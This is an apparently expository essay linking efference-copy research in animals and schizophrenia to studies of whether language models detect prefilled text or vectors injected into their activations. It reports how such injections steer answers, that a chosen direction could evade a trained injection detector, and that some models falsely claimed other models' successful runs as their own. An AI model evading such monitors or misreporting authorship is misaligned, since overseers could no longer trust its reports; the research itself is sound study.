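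On the new account, inner speech consists of predicted sound, so without a prediction there would be no inner speech. The account therefore has to attribute hearing voices to a distorted prediction rather than a missing one. It also doesn't explain why many people experience their ordinary inner speech as silent.

### Evidence from schizophrenia

About 60 to 80% of people diagnosed with schizophrenia or a related disorder hear voices, according to *Corollary discharge dysfunction in auditory verbal hallucinations*. Over a dozen experiments have found that talking suppresses the auditory cortex less in people who have schizophrenia or are at high risk of it. In the force-matching task, patients also press too hard, but significantly less than healthy people, so they are more accurate.

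Giersch, Lalanne and Isope (2016), in *Implicit Timing as the Missing Link between Neurobiological and Self Disorders*, argue that the copy is at least partly intact. Patients automatically correct their movements when experimenters distort the visual feedback, and they adjust their grip normally before hitting a pendulum. The copy may also arrive late. In one experiment, pressing a key produced a tone immediately or after a short delay. Patients suppressed the immediate tone only weakly, but they suppressed a tone delayed by 50 milliseconds as strongly as healthy people suppressed an immediate one. However, a delay this short can't explain the force-matching result, because people in that task press for three seconds.

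The first recordings during inner speech were ambiguous. Ford and Mathalon had people silently repeat sentences such as "That was really stupid" while sounds played. The N1 was smaller during inner speech than at rest in healthy people but not in patients, and Ford and Mathalon took this as a failure of the copy. Swiney and Sousa noticed that the same researchers had attributed another small N1, in patients at rest, to inner speech that was not suppressed and kept the auditory cortex busy. If a small N1 can indicate either working or failed suppression, it can't test the theory.

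In *Corollary Discharge Dysfunction to Inner Speech*, Whitford, Chung and colleagues (2025) reduced this ambiguity by using the task with matching and non-matching syllables. They tested patients in Sydney and Hong Kong who currently heard voices, patients who did not, and healthy people. The table gives the average change in the N1, in microvolts, compared with listening only, calculated from the midpoints of the reported confidence intervals. Effect sizes are in brackets, and only those of 0.38 or more are statistically significant.

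| Group | Matching syllable | Non-matching syllable |
|---|---|---|
| 43 healthy people | 0.7 weaker (0.38) | 0.2 weaker (0.08) |
| 55 patients who heard voices | 1.4 stronger (0.41) | 0.4 stronger (0.18) |
| 44 patients who did not | 0.2 stronger (0.09) | 1.3 weaker (0.43) |

Whitford and colleagues had predicted that the patients who heard voices would show no suppression. Instead, inner speech strengthened their response to the matching sound. A missing copy would not explain this, because without a prediction of "ba", the brain should respond to "ba" and "bi" alike, whatever the person was imagining. These patients' response did depend on the imagined syllable, so information about it must have reached the auditory system, where it had the opposite of its usual effect. A delayed copy doesn't obviously explain a stronger response either.

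The patients who did not hear voices were also expected to resemble healthy people, but did not. Many of them had heard voices in the past, but those with and without such a history showed similar patterns. Whitford and colleagues propose that in schizophrenia generally, inner speech boosts the response to a matching sound, and that voices occur when the boost is especially strong. The evidence for the second claim is thin. Across all patients, the correlation between the change in the N1 for matching sounds and the severity of the voices had a magnitude of only 0.22. The comparison between non-matching sounds and listening only, for which nobody had predicted a relationship, gave a stronger correlation of 0.40.

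Inattention is an unlikely explanation, because if the patients had not imagined the syllables, their responses would have been alike in all three conditions. The patients who heard voices were taking higher doses of medication on average than the other patients, but dose did not correlate significantly with the N1 differences.

All these experiments compare groups of people, and don't show what the brain does when someone starts hearing a voice. The NYU Langone group that traced the speech signal to the motor cortex plans to test whether the same circuit is active just before hallucinations induced by brain stimulation.

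### Thoughts without a prior command

The boldest part of Feinberg and Frith's argument concerns *thought insertion*, the belief that another person's thoughts are occurring in one's own mind. An efference copy requires a command to copy, but Sterzer, Mishara and colleagues (2016) argue in *Thought Insertion as a Self-Disturbance* that thoughts have no such command. People intend to raise an arm, but they don't normally intend to have a thought before having it. If they did, that intention would be a thought too, which would need a further intention, and so on endlessly.

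The regress depends on treating the intention as another thought. Swiney and Sousa allow it to be a motor intention, and a motor command need not be conscious. The monkey's brain sends a copy of each saccade command without the monkey first thinking about the command. In the same way, the brain could plan the words of a silent sentence before the person becomes aware of them. This is a good answer for inner speech but not for wordless thought, where it is unclear what the command would specify. The syllable experiments don't help here, because the volunteers know exactly what to say and when. The results support a prediction for deliberate inner speech but don't test spontaneous thinking.

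Sterzer and colleagues also doubt that a comparator would serve any purpose for thoughts. Thoughts normally come only from the person who has them, so they are not mixed with exafference as the signals from a fish's receptors are. Inner speech is a partial exception because it affects the same auditory areas that respond to other people's voices, so the two could be confused.

Even if the brain does predict thoughts, failed predictions are common and usually harmless. A name or a tune can come to mind unexpectedly and still feel like one's own. If every unpredicted thought felt foreign, these *unbidden thoughts* would feel inserted. *An integral forward model of agency experience in thought and action* replies that a prediction error makes a thought feel foreign only if it persists, and doesn't disturb the sense of agency if the brain quickly accounts for it. This separates unbidden thoughts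 from inserted ones, but until someone can measure how long such an error lasts, it mostly restates the difference that needs explaining.

Lœvenbruck and colleagues (2018) instead separate *agency*, the sense of having produced something, from *ownership*, the sense that it is one's own. In their model of inner speech, agency comes from a match between the intended and predicted words, whereas ownership comes from sensory feedback. An unbidden thought could then feel like one's own without feeling self-produced. However, the model describes language and bases ownership on sensory feedback, which a wordless thought may lack.

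A further objection is that a missing or faulty prediction might make a thought feel strange, but would not explain why patients often attribute it to someone in particular, such as a neighbour or a god. Defenders of the theory have always accepted that something must also go wrong with the patient's beliefs. Swiney and Sousa compare the feeling to an optical illusion in which two equal lines look unequal even after one has measured them. A person might likewise judge that a voice must be their own, because the room is empty, and still *feel* that it is not. The comparator would at most explain the feeling, and the attribution to a neighbour would have to come from the patient's reasoning. For heard voices, the revised account can go slightly further, since inner speech with the wrong pitch or accent might sound like somebody else, but it is uncertain whether inserted thoughts sound unusual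 at all.

Other explanations of inserted thoughts don't involve an efference copy. *Agency and Anxiety* describes Billon's view that patients encounter an inserted thought much as they would a sentence in a book: they understand it but have no experience of thinking it. *Voices and Thoughts in Psychosis* summarises Roessler's view that people normally know their thoughts by following the course of their own thinking, and that an inserted thought makes no sense as part of that course. This would at least explain why the thought seems to need another author. But a tune that comes to mind during a conversation doesn't fit into the course of someone's thinking either, and it rarely seems to belong to anyone else.

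## A language model asked whether it meant a word it did not write

People who hear voices seem to disown words their own brains produced. An experimenter can put a language model in the opposite position by prefilling its turn with a word the model did not generate. The model could identify the word as foreign if it fit badly with the surrounding text or conflicted with some record of what the model was about to write.

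### An answer of "bread"

Lindsey (2025) tested this on several of Anthropic's Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. The user showed the model a sentence, such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly", and asked for the word that came to mind. The experimenter filled in the model's answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". The user then asked whether the model had meant to say that or it was an accident. The models typically replied, correctly, that it was an accident.

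Lindsey then used concept injection to change the model's activations before the inserted word. To get a vector for "bread", Lindsey asked the model "Tell me about bread", recorded its activations just before the answer, and subtracted the average activations for 100 other words. When Lindsey added this vector at the positions of the clock sentence, Claude Opus 4.1 more often replied that it had meant to say "bread". It also invented reasons why the word had come to mind, and in one case it then retracted the claim.

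Lindsey repeated the test with 50 random pairs of a sentence and a word, and counted how often the model denied having meant the word. Any disturbance of the activations might make a model less sure of its answer, so Lindsey compared three conditions: no injection, injection of the inserted word's concept, and injection of a random other word's concept. Injecting the matching concept reduced denials more than injecting the unrelated one.

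In another control, the injection came later, while the model was reading the question about whether it had meant the word, and it had no similar effect. So it isn't enough for the concept of "bread" to be active when the model answers; it has to be active before the word appears.

The effect was largest when Lindsey injected the concept slightly more than halfway through the model's layers. Injecting it about two thirds of the way through, where the model most often reported injected concepts, did not make the model accept the word.

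Claude Opus 4.1 and its predecessor Opus 4 showed the largest effects, and many of the other models showed smaller ones. The smaller effects are weak evidence, because Lindsey reported each model's largest reduction across all the layers and injection strengths tried. The largest of many noisy differences is usually above zero even if the injection does nothing.

### Recomputing an answer or looking it up

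Someone who finds an odd note in their own handwriting can ask whether they would ever write such a thing, or try to remember writing it. A language model could similarly go back to the clock sentence, work out what it would have said, and compare that with "bread", or it could consult activations that remain from when it first prepared its answer.

The first method needs only the words of the sentence, which attention can read from the early layers. Lindsey's injection was in the middle layers and left the early layers at those positions unchanged. A model that recomputed everything from the words should therefore have kept denying that it meant "bread". Opus 4.1 must have used something the middle layers had already computed.

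That something need not be an intention, and Lindsey describes a spectrum between the raw input and a finished plan. The injection may have changed how the middle layers represented the sentence, so that it seemed related to bread. "Bread" would then be a reasonable answer, whether or not the model had planned to give it. Lindsey also measured whether the model could still repeat the sentence exactly, to check that the injection hadn't overwritten the text. But a model can copy a sentence without interpreting it correctly. A more direct test would inject the concept only at the position where the model chooses its answer, leaving the representation of the sentence unchanged.

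Lindsey suggests *concordance heads* might make the comparison. An attention head computes two vectors at each position, a *query* and a *key*. The better the query at one position matches the key at an earlier one, the more information the head carries over from the earlier position. In a concordance head, the query would represent the word that appeared and the key the word the model had prepared.

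A small example with invented numbers shows how this would produce Lindsey's results. The first component of each vector stands for time, the second for bread and the third for silver. The match between two vectors is the sum of the products of their corresponding components.

| Situation | Key (what the model prepared) | Query (the word that appeared) | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| No injection | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | 0 |
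| "Bread" injected before the word | (1, 0.8, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | 0.8 |
| "Silver" injected before the word | (1, 0, 0.8) | (0, 1, 0) | 0 |
| "Bread" injected after the word | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | 0 |

Such heads would also explain why the depth of the injection matters. If the heads are just past the middle of the network, an injection at two thirds of the depth comes too late for them to read. This is speculation, though, since the experiment shows that earlier activations affect the answer but doesn't identify the heads that read them.

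### The comparison with an efference copy

Lindsey treats the result as a form of introspection. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) discusses it alongside comparator accounts of human action and speech, but warns that similar verbal reports can make the underlying mechanisms look more alike than they are.

The closest biological parallel is probably stimulation of a monkey's superior colliculus, which seems to have produced a copy of a command the monkey had not planned. Lindsey's injection may likewise have created a record of a plan the model had never formed, and the model later answered as if that record were genuine.

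Other parts of the biological mechanism are missing. Nothing in the experiment suggests that the model subtracts the expected word or processes it more weakly, so the stored activations are not an efference copy in the narrow sense. They are at most a corollary discharge, and only loosely, because they stay where they are until a later computation reads them, whereas the mormyrid's corollary discharge reaches the electrosensory lobe with every pulse.

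The language model also needs a forward model less than the fish does. It computes probabilities for tokens and then receives a token as input, so little translation is needed between the two.

Lindsey's question is also somewhat ambiguous. If sampling picks a very unlikely word and someone asks whether the model meant to say it, "it was an accident" is a fair answer, even though nobody else inserted the word. The experiment therefore tests whether a word fits what the model had prepared, which is usually but not always the same as whether the model produced it.

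### Surprise while reading

An animal's comparator works whether or not anyone asks for its result. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) looked for something similar in open models. These models are well behind the best of 2026, but anyone can study their internals. The study measured how uncertain a model is about the next token as it reads different texts, using *entropy*, *H* = -Σ *p* ln *p*, where the sum runs over the probabilities *p* of all possible next tokens. Entropy is 0 when the model is certain and 0.69 when two tokens each have a probability of one half.

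For Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a chat model made by Meta, the median entropy was 0.02 on its own chat answers and 1.74 on ordinary web pages. Much of that gap could come from the difference between chats and web pages. G. and Lindsey therefore had five chat models answer the same 20 questions, then read all the answers. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's, so the effect can't come from one model writing more predictable text than the rest. The difference between own and other answers was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and between 0.1 and 0.4 at about 70 billion. The version of Llama without chat training did not show this effect.

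Part of the effect comes from a signal that resembles a prediction error. The *surprise* of a token is *S* = -ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model had given it. G. and Lindsey found that entropy at the next position, *H*′, depends roughly on how far the surprise exceeds what the model's own uncertainty would lead one to expect:

(*H*′ - *H*) / *H* ≈ *a* × (*S* - *H*) / *H* + *β*

The sensitivity *a* was similar in all the settings G. and Lindsey tested. The constant *β* was close to zero for web text but strongly negative in chats, where the model became more certain even after a token exactly as surprising as expected. The model also represents surprise internally. When they pushed the activations towards higher surprise, the output entropy rose, so this representation affects what the model does next.

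When a model samples from its own unmodified probabilities, the average surprise equals the entropy, so *S* - *H* averages zero. This difference is still not a good test of authorship, because text from outside can be less surprising to a model than what it writes itself. Suppose the model gives one word a probability of 0.5 and two others 0.25 each. The average surprise of its own choices is 1.04, but if someone else always inserts the most likely word, the surprise is only 0.69.

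### Swapping the question after the answer

G. and Lindsey also tested whether Llama could detect when someone had prefilled its answer. They told it that half of its answers would be prefilled, then asked it to answer a question and judge whether this had happened. The questions came in pairs. One was open, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and the other asked for a particular example, such as haggis. The model usually settles on a topic for the open question before writing, so a prefilled answer that begins with "Haggis is" probably conflicts with its choice.

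G. and Lindsey then swapped the stored vectors through which attention reads the question. In one direction of the swap, they began with a case where Llama had answered the open question freely and correctly reported no prefill. When they substituted the vectors from the haggis question, Llama reported a prefill. They could induce this error for all eight topics, though for some the swap had to begin at the right moment.

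They also tested the reverse, prefilling the answer to the open question with "Haggis is" or its equivalent for each of five topics. Llama gave the verdict "prefilled" a probability between 0.56 and 0.99. After they swapped in the vectors of the matching specific question, that probability fell below 0.01 for four topics and to 0.16 for the fifth.

The swap worked even when it was made after the answer was complete, just before Llama assessed it. So Llama makes the comparison when it judges the answer, not while it reads the text. The comparison also doesn't use the surprise signal. When G. and Lindsey applied only the part of the change that lies in the directions representing surprise and entropy, the verdict stayed the same. Applying the rest reproduced the full effect.

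G. and Lindsey interpret the swapped vectors as a stored intention, but those vectors also contain the question. After the swap, the model may have read its answer as a reply to a question about haggis. An answer about haggis would then seem normal and one about pizza out of place, even if the model had no record of what it had planned. This is a bigger problem here than in the "bread" experiment, because the swap replaced everything that attention could read from the question, including the early layers.

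### Flagging a text and departing from it

A single odd word is an easy case. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested longer insertions on questions of taste, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbusters. They kept only questions that a model answered the same way across seven wordings, which left 652 for Claude Opus 4.5. They then inserted text that argued for the option the model normally rejects. The model had written this text itself, on instruction, in a separate conversation.

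Wang and colleagues measured two things. *Detection* means that the model answers "not me" when asked afterwards whether it wrote everything in its turns. *Resistance* means that the model departs from the inserted position and usually returns to its normal preference. For Opus 4.5, the results depended on where the text went:

| Inserted text | Flagged as foreign | Flagged, but followed anyway | Not flagged, but departed from |
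|---|---|---|---|
| Beginning of the model's reasoning | 34% | 11% | 25% |
| Beginning of its answer | 35% | 28% | 12% |
| A complete earlier turn | 9% | 4% | 28% |

In this test, Opus 4.5 missed most insertions but never flagged an answer it had produced itself, so its false positive rate was 0%. Averaging its detection rate with the share of genuine answers it accepted gives a *balanced accuracy* of 55 to 68%, where guessing would give 50%.

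Flagging and departing were only loosely related. Across all eight models and all conditions, the correlation between balanced accuracy and resistance was 0.08. This compares models and conditions rather than single answers, but the table shows a similar pattern within a single model. Opus 4.5 flagged without departing, or departed without flagging, in about a third of the trials or more.

A model can depart from a text without recognising it as foreign, because it only has to prefer the other option. The odds of a departure were 6.5 to 32 times as high, depending on the model, when the inserted text argued against the model's preference as when it argued for it. The effect on flagging was much smaller. Opus 4.5 also departed more often on questions it normally answered more consistently, but it flagged the text about equally often regardless of consistency.

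When Wang and colleagues inserted reasoning about moral questions or the model's own conduct, Opus 4.5 departed from it 87% of the time, compared with 49% for questions of taste, but its balanced accuracy at detecting the insertion fell from 67% to 53%. When it departed from the inserted text on these topics, it almost never wrote that the text came from somewhere else. It sometimes rejected the text as its own mistake, for example by saying that it had been overthinking.

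### Writing style as evidence of authorship

Style had the opposite pattern of effects. Wang and colleagues had other models rephrase the inserted texts while keeping the arguments the same. This multiplied the odds that Opus 4.5 would flag a text by 4.7, enough to raise a 20% chance to 54%. The factor was 23 for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, but rephrasing had no effect on flagging by Google's Gemini 3 Flash. It made little difference to whether models departed from the text.

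To make the style of the inserted text more authentic, the researchers also showed the model five of its own normal answers to imitate before it wrote the text. The detection rates for Opus 4.5 fell from 34, 35 and 9% to 6, 0 and 0%.

This result is evidence that the model does not flag text mainly by checking it against a stored intention. The imitated texts still argued for the option that the model normally rejects, so comparing them with what it had been about to say should still have revealed a conflict. The model seems instead to have flagged text based on whether it sounded like its own writing. It might still use stored activations for a single word, as in the "bread" experiment, where there is hardly any style to judge.

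Models differ greatly in their sensitivity to style. When Wang and colleagues had the inserted text rewritten in pirate dialect, Opus 4.5 flagged it 93% of the time, but the open models DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3-coder almost never did. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models' internal representation of who wrote a text depends more on its style than on the label that marks its source.

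Opus 4.5 did worse when the question didn't mention tampering and much better when it could reason before answering, which raised its balanced accuracy for inserted reasoning to 96%. But in 97% of the cases where it flagged inserted reasoning, its explanation cited an unusual structure, mainly the visible markers around the reasoning, which it rarely writes when answering a casual question. These explanations may not give the real cause of its verdicts, but they suggest that the high score depended a lot on how the experimenters had formatted the text.

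Models hardly ever mention an inserted turn unless asked. Wang and colleagues replaced one assistant turn in existing conversations and had 14 models continue them. Fewer than 1% of each model's continuations mentioned possible tampering. When asked to find the replaced turn, the same models often could. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with an 80% chance of giving a randomly chosen replacement a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen original. But the original turns came from public collections of conversations, not from the tested models, so this part of the study measures whether a model can spot a turn that doesn't match its surroundings, which an outside reader could also do.

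### Successful work and stray tags

Wang and colleagues also tested six models on longer transcripts, including attempts to fix faults in real software. The models judged their own complete runs and runs by other models. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were more likely to claim a run as their own if it had succeeded. In one case, Gemini saw a successful repair by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and replied that it remembered "the whole thinking process". Claude Opus 4.6 made the opposite error and disowned nearly everything, including most of its own successful runs. The test with questions of taste produced no false alarms, but that result evidently does not carry over to other models and longer tasks.

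Accuracy also varied with the type of transcript. Opus 4.5 did well on the software tasks but close to chance on ordinary chats, while GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern. A general ability to recognise one's own output should give more consistent accuracy across transcript types.

The test software accidentally created one of the cues. When it reloaded saved conversations, it added tags to messages written by GPT-5.2. People who viewed the transcripts in the software couldn't see these tags, but the models could, and Opus 4.5 sometimes cited them as evidence that it had not written a message. Removing the tags changed its attribution rate for chats by 24 percentage points.

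The content of a transcript can mislead in the same way. Wang and colleagues showed models long transcripts in which an AI system seriously misbehaved, and Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of them. They had no comparable transcripts that Opus 4.5 had written, so they could not measure false positives. The model may have recognised that it had not written the text, or it may have answered "not me" because the behaviour was unlike its own.

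Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 were the newest models in these tests, and their developers have since released more capable ones. The tests covered only what the models wrote, so they can't show whether any model consulted stored activations. Finding out would require combining the two approaches by inserting text in the model's own style, changing only the activations from which it had prepared its answer, and checking whether its verdict changes.

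## Language models that notice a change to their activations

In the prefill tests, the foreign words were in the text, so the model could judge them by their style or fit, but a change to a model's activations adds no text to judge. If a researcher adds a vector to the residual stream and the model reports it before writing anything odd, the report must depend on something inside the computation. Of the three kinds of unexpected computation, a change to activations most resembles exafference.

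### Asking about an injected concept

The main experiment in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* uses the same concept vectors as the "bread" test. Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its network and would do so on some trials. The model then had to say whether it detected one and what it was about. From just before this question until the end of the answer, Lindsey changed the activations *h* at one layer to

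*h*′ = *h* + *αv*

where *v* is the concept vector and *α* the strength of the injection. If *α* was too small, the model usually noticed nothing. If it was too large, the concept took over the answer. After a strong injection of "vegetables", for example, the model wrote that fruits and vegetables were good for it. Strengths of 2 and 4 worked best, about two thirds of the way through the layers.

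An answer counted as a success if it was coherent, claimed to detect an injected concept, and named the right concept only after making that claim. The order matters because a model with "ocean" injected into its activations soon starts to write about oceans, and could then infer the injection from its own words. In one trial, the model denied any injection, wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of a sentence, called the word odd, and changed its answer.

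Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one, though a sample that small is compatible with a false positive rate of up to 3%.

Lindsey tested two simple explanations. Injection might make the model say "yes" to anything, but the same vectors did not produce more "yes" answers to unrelated questions whose answer is "no". The model might also claim a detection just so it can mention the concept. When the prompt invited it to talk about any concept if it detected nothing, its success rate was still 18%.

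The ability is narrow, however. Random vectors had to be much larger than concept vectors to have any effect, and even then the model noticed only 9 in 100. When Lindsey did not explain the experiment and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers hinted at the injected concept.

Lindsey suggests that the model may have a mechanism that responds when activations deviate from their expected values. Since the expected values depend on the prompt, a fixed standard wouldn't be enough. The model would need what is called a forward model in animals, in this case one of its own activations, though Lindsey doesn't make this comparison.

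### A default "no" and what lifts it

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, looked for the mechanism by which Gemma3-27B, an open Google model with 62 layers, detects changes to its activations. They injected 500 concepts at layer 37. The model reported an injection on about 39% of these trials and on none of the trials without one.

To follow the signal, they used *transcoders*, which approximate part of a layer's work as a sum of many separate *features*. Each feature tends to respond to something recognisable, such as words about geology. The path from injection to answer has four steps:

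1. The injected vector shifts the residual stream at layer 37.
2. In the next few layers, features that Macar and colleagues call *evidence carriers* become more active as the injection gets stronger. There are hundreds of thousands of them, and each responds to particular directions.
3. The evidence carriers suppress *gate* features, which lie mostly in layer 45 and beyond. Without an injection, the gates are active and promote the answer "No".
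4. With the gates suppressed, the model can answer "Yes".

The two stages are needed because a gate is most active without an injection and becomes less active when the injected vector points either way along a line. One feature that simply rises or falls with its input can't do this, but two carriers with opposite preferences can. If *x* is the size of the injection along the line, a simplified gate with invented numbers is

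gate = max(0, 10 - 3 × [max(0, *x*) + max(0, -*x*)])

The gate's activity is 10 when *x* is 0, 4 when *x* is 2 or -2, and 0 when *x* is 4 or -4.

Macar and colleagues tested the gates in both directions, as Poulet and Hedwig had tested the cricket's interneuron. When they reset the most important gates to their normal values during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the suppressed values into trials without an injection, the model reported an injection up to 25.1% of the time. So many evidence carriers contribute to detection that removing a small group of them made little difference. Removing the 200 features that most strongly promoted "Yes" had no meaningful effect either, so detection seems to depend on suppressing "No" rather than promoting "Yes".

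The study also provides evidence against a single "yes" direction in the activations. If there were one, a vector and its opposite could not both trigger a detection. But for pairs of concepts that the model usually noticed, the difference between the two vectors and the opposite of that difference both triggered detections in 23.3% of cases.

These findings do not show that Gemma compares its activations with a prediction. The circuit looks more like a default answer with a very large number of detectors that can override it. A carrier for geological terms that responds when "granite" is injected would presumably also respond to a text about granite, so the circuit might also react to some unusual prompts.

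### Where in training the ability arises

OLMo-3.1-32B has a published version from each stage of its training. The model first learned to predict text, then to imitate example answers. The third stage, *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), trained it on pairs of answers to make the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. The last stage was reinforcement learning.

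Macar and colleagues tested these versions and also retrained the second one in several ways. The table gives the detection rate minus the false positive rate, in percentage points.

| Version of the model | Detections minus false positives |
|---|---|
| Published, after imitating example answers | -11.5 |
| Published, after DPO | +9.8 |
| Retrained with DPO | +14.4 |
| Retrained with preferences shuffled | +0.6 |
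| Retrained with preferences reversed | -21.8 |
| Retrained on preferred answers only | -13.5 |

A negative number means that the model claimed an injection more often when there was none than when there was one. The ability first appeared with DPO, although nobody had trained the model to detect injections, and it depended on the contrast between better and worse answers. Removing any one type of data preserved the effect, so the subject of the data made little difference.

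Macar and colleagues don't know why the contrast has this effect. One possibility is that it gives the model a firm default answer of "no", which an injection can then change. Gemma's base version, which lacks this training, reported an injection on 42.3% of trials without one and about as often on trials with one. Its main gate also showed a much weaker version of the usual pattern.

Later training also seems to hide part of the ability. Chat models learn to refuse some requests, and one direction in their activations largely controls these refusals. Removing this direction from Gemma raised detection at a lower injection strength from 10.8% to 63.8%, though false positives also rose, from 0 to 7.3%. In another test, the researchers trained a constant vector on 400 concepts and added it to the model permanently, which raised detection of 100 other concepts by about 75 percentage points,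 without false positives.

### A signal missing from the answer

*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar hidden signal in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. The researchers injected a concept only while the model processed the first message and a fixed reply, then stopped the injection before asking the model about it. As in the "bread" experiment, the injection could affect the model's answer only through the vectors that attention had stored from the earlier text.

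The model's answers gave almost no sign that it had detected the injection, which raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. But the *logit lens*, a method that converts the residual stream at an intermediate layer into token probabilities as if that layer were the last, revealed a signal for "yes". The signal emerged around layer 48 of 64, peaked around layers 58 to 62, and dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues consider Gemma's gates a plausible counterpart to this drop, but they have not tested whether Qwen has similar features.

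They then added to the prompt a document that explained how a transformer could access its earlier states. With the document, an injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.8% to 39.9%.

The middle layers also held information about which of nine concepts had been injected. *Mutual information* measures how much the model's choice reveals about the true concept. With nine equally likely concepts, the maximum is log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits, and the best prompt reached 1.66 bits. The model identified "programming" 99.9% of the time but never identified "cats" or "bread".

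Detection depended on the prompt in ways that are hard to explain. The highest balanced accuracy, 84%, came from meaningless filler text followed by a vague question about whether some concept seemed salient. A prompt with the false claim that researchers had retrained the model's weights worked about as well as one with the true description. In Llama-3.3-70B, the explanatory document lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. Anyone using such answers for monitoring would have to calibrate them for each model and prompt.

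### Training a model to report injections

In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven open models to report when any of 500 concepts was injected into their activations, then tested them on 121 other concepts. The best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of the injections, up from 7.9% before fine-tuning, and named 71.2% of the concepts, with no false positives. The weakest model detected 43.3% of the injections.

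Fonseca Rivera and Africa also worked out how well an ideal detector could do. Suppose that after a prompt *x*, the activations vary around a mean *μ*(*x*) according to a normal distribution with covariance *Σ*. If the detector knows the direction *v*, the best it can do is to compute

*s* = *v*ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*h*′ - *μ*(*x*))

and report an injection when *s* exceeds a threshold. The bracket contains the difference between the actual activations and those expected after this prompt, which is a prediction error. *Σ*⁻¹ gives less weight to directions in which the activations vary a lot anyway, and *v*ᵀ picks out the part that points in the injected direction. The signal-to-noise ratio is

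SNR = *α* √(*v*ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ *v*)

Suppose the activations normally vary with a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 10 in another. An injection of size 4 is 4 standard deviations in the first direction and 0.4 in the second. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector would catch about 95% of these injections in the first direction and 3% in the second.

The formula implies that detection should improve steeply with strength, and it did. Gemma 2 9B's detection rate was 0% at a strength of 0.5, 56% at 1 and 94% at 2. The ideal detector requires *v* in advance, and the fine-tuned model has a similar limitation. Fonseca Rivera and Africa tested the model on vectors of equal length derived by other methods. *Cosine similarity* is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles.

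| How the vector was derived | Similarity to training vectors | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 1.00 | 89% |
| Logistic regression | 0.86 | 91% |
| Ridge regression | 0.70 | 64% |
| First principal component | 0.29 | 1% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.24 | 9% |
| Random direction | 0.00 | 0% |

The result for random directions partly comes from the training, which included random vectors with "no injection" as the right answer. The failure on principal components is more worrying, because someone who wanted to avoid detection could choose one.

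Models fine-tuned to detect an injection were no better at resisting it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa asked five models 150 factual questions while injecting a vector for a particular wrong answer. Fine-tuning raised the rate at which Gemma 2 9B gave that answer from 14.1% to 39.6%, and raised the rates of the other four models by 4 to 14 percentage points. Part of the increase occurred because strong injections often made the original models produce nonsense, which didn't count as the wrong answer, while the fine-tuned models stayed fluent.

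Fine-tuning itself also harmed the models. Even without an injection, Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 23% of harmful requests, up from 1% before fine-tuning. Gemma's score on a test of school mathematics fell from 82.8% to 13%, though applying the fine-tuning at 90% strength raised it to 33.2% without reducing detection.

Fonseca Rivera and Africa suggest that the detection signal leads to a verbal report but does not feed back to counteract the injection. In a fruit fly, by contrast, the signal that distinguishes outside motion from the fly's own also drives the corrective turn. To correct itself, a model would probably have to be trained to give the right answer despite the disturbance.

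### Detecting without identifying

A model may notice a change to its activations without being able to identify it. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) injected 821 concepts into two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer for each measure, Qwen reported 53.9% of the injections but named the right concept on only 13.9% of trials.

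When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time, and "apple" was also Llama's most common mistake. The models' wrong guesses were usually common, concrete and pleasant things. If the models could read the content of an injection, one would expect many near misses instead, such as "river" for "ocean".

Three more experiments separated the two abilities:

- Lederman and Mahowald put the injected concept's name into the model's mouth earlier in the conversation. This improved naming more than detection and caused no false positives.
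- When they stopped the injection before Qwen began its answer, it detected almost as many injections but mentioned the concept much less often, especially after injections in later layers.
- With an injection at layer 35, wrong guesses appeared after about 12 words and correct ones after about 43.

So the model seems to name concepts correctly mostly because the injection keeps influencing the text after the model has claimed a detection. The work on Gemma also suggests this. Resetting the gates removed about three quarters of the detections, but when the model had to name a concept regardless, its success rate fell only from 57.7% to 46.2%.

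Pearson-Vogel and colleagues partly disagree. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, prompts that improved detection also tended to improve identification, with a correlation of 0.68. But they found no significant correlation in two larger models, and accept that information about a concept can persist in the activations without the model recognising it.

Lederman and Mahowald also found that some "yes" answers had little to do with introspection. At many injection layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. Even at one of the better settings, it claimed to feel as though it had hands on 29% of trials and agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow on 16.3%. It said "yes" more often when asked about its own injection, so the false claims don't explain the whole effect at those layers.

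### Losing confidence in "no"

The forum post *Introspection or entropy?* argues that an injection merely makes a model less sure of its answers. Its tests on 14 open models measured the *log-odds* of "yes", the natural logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of "no". Log-odds show changes that a count of answers can miss. A shift from -2 to 1 raises the probability of "yes" from 12% to 73%. An equally large shift from -10 to -7 raises it from 0.005% to 0.09%, and the model still almost always says "no". Lindsey's control counted answers, so it could have missed such a shift.

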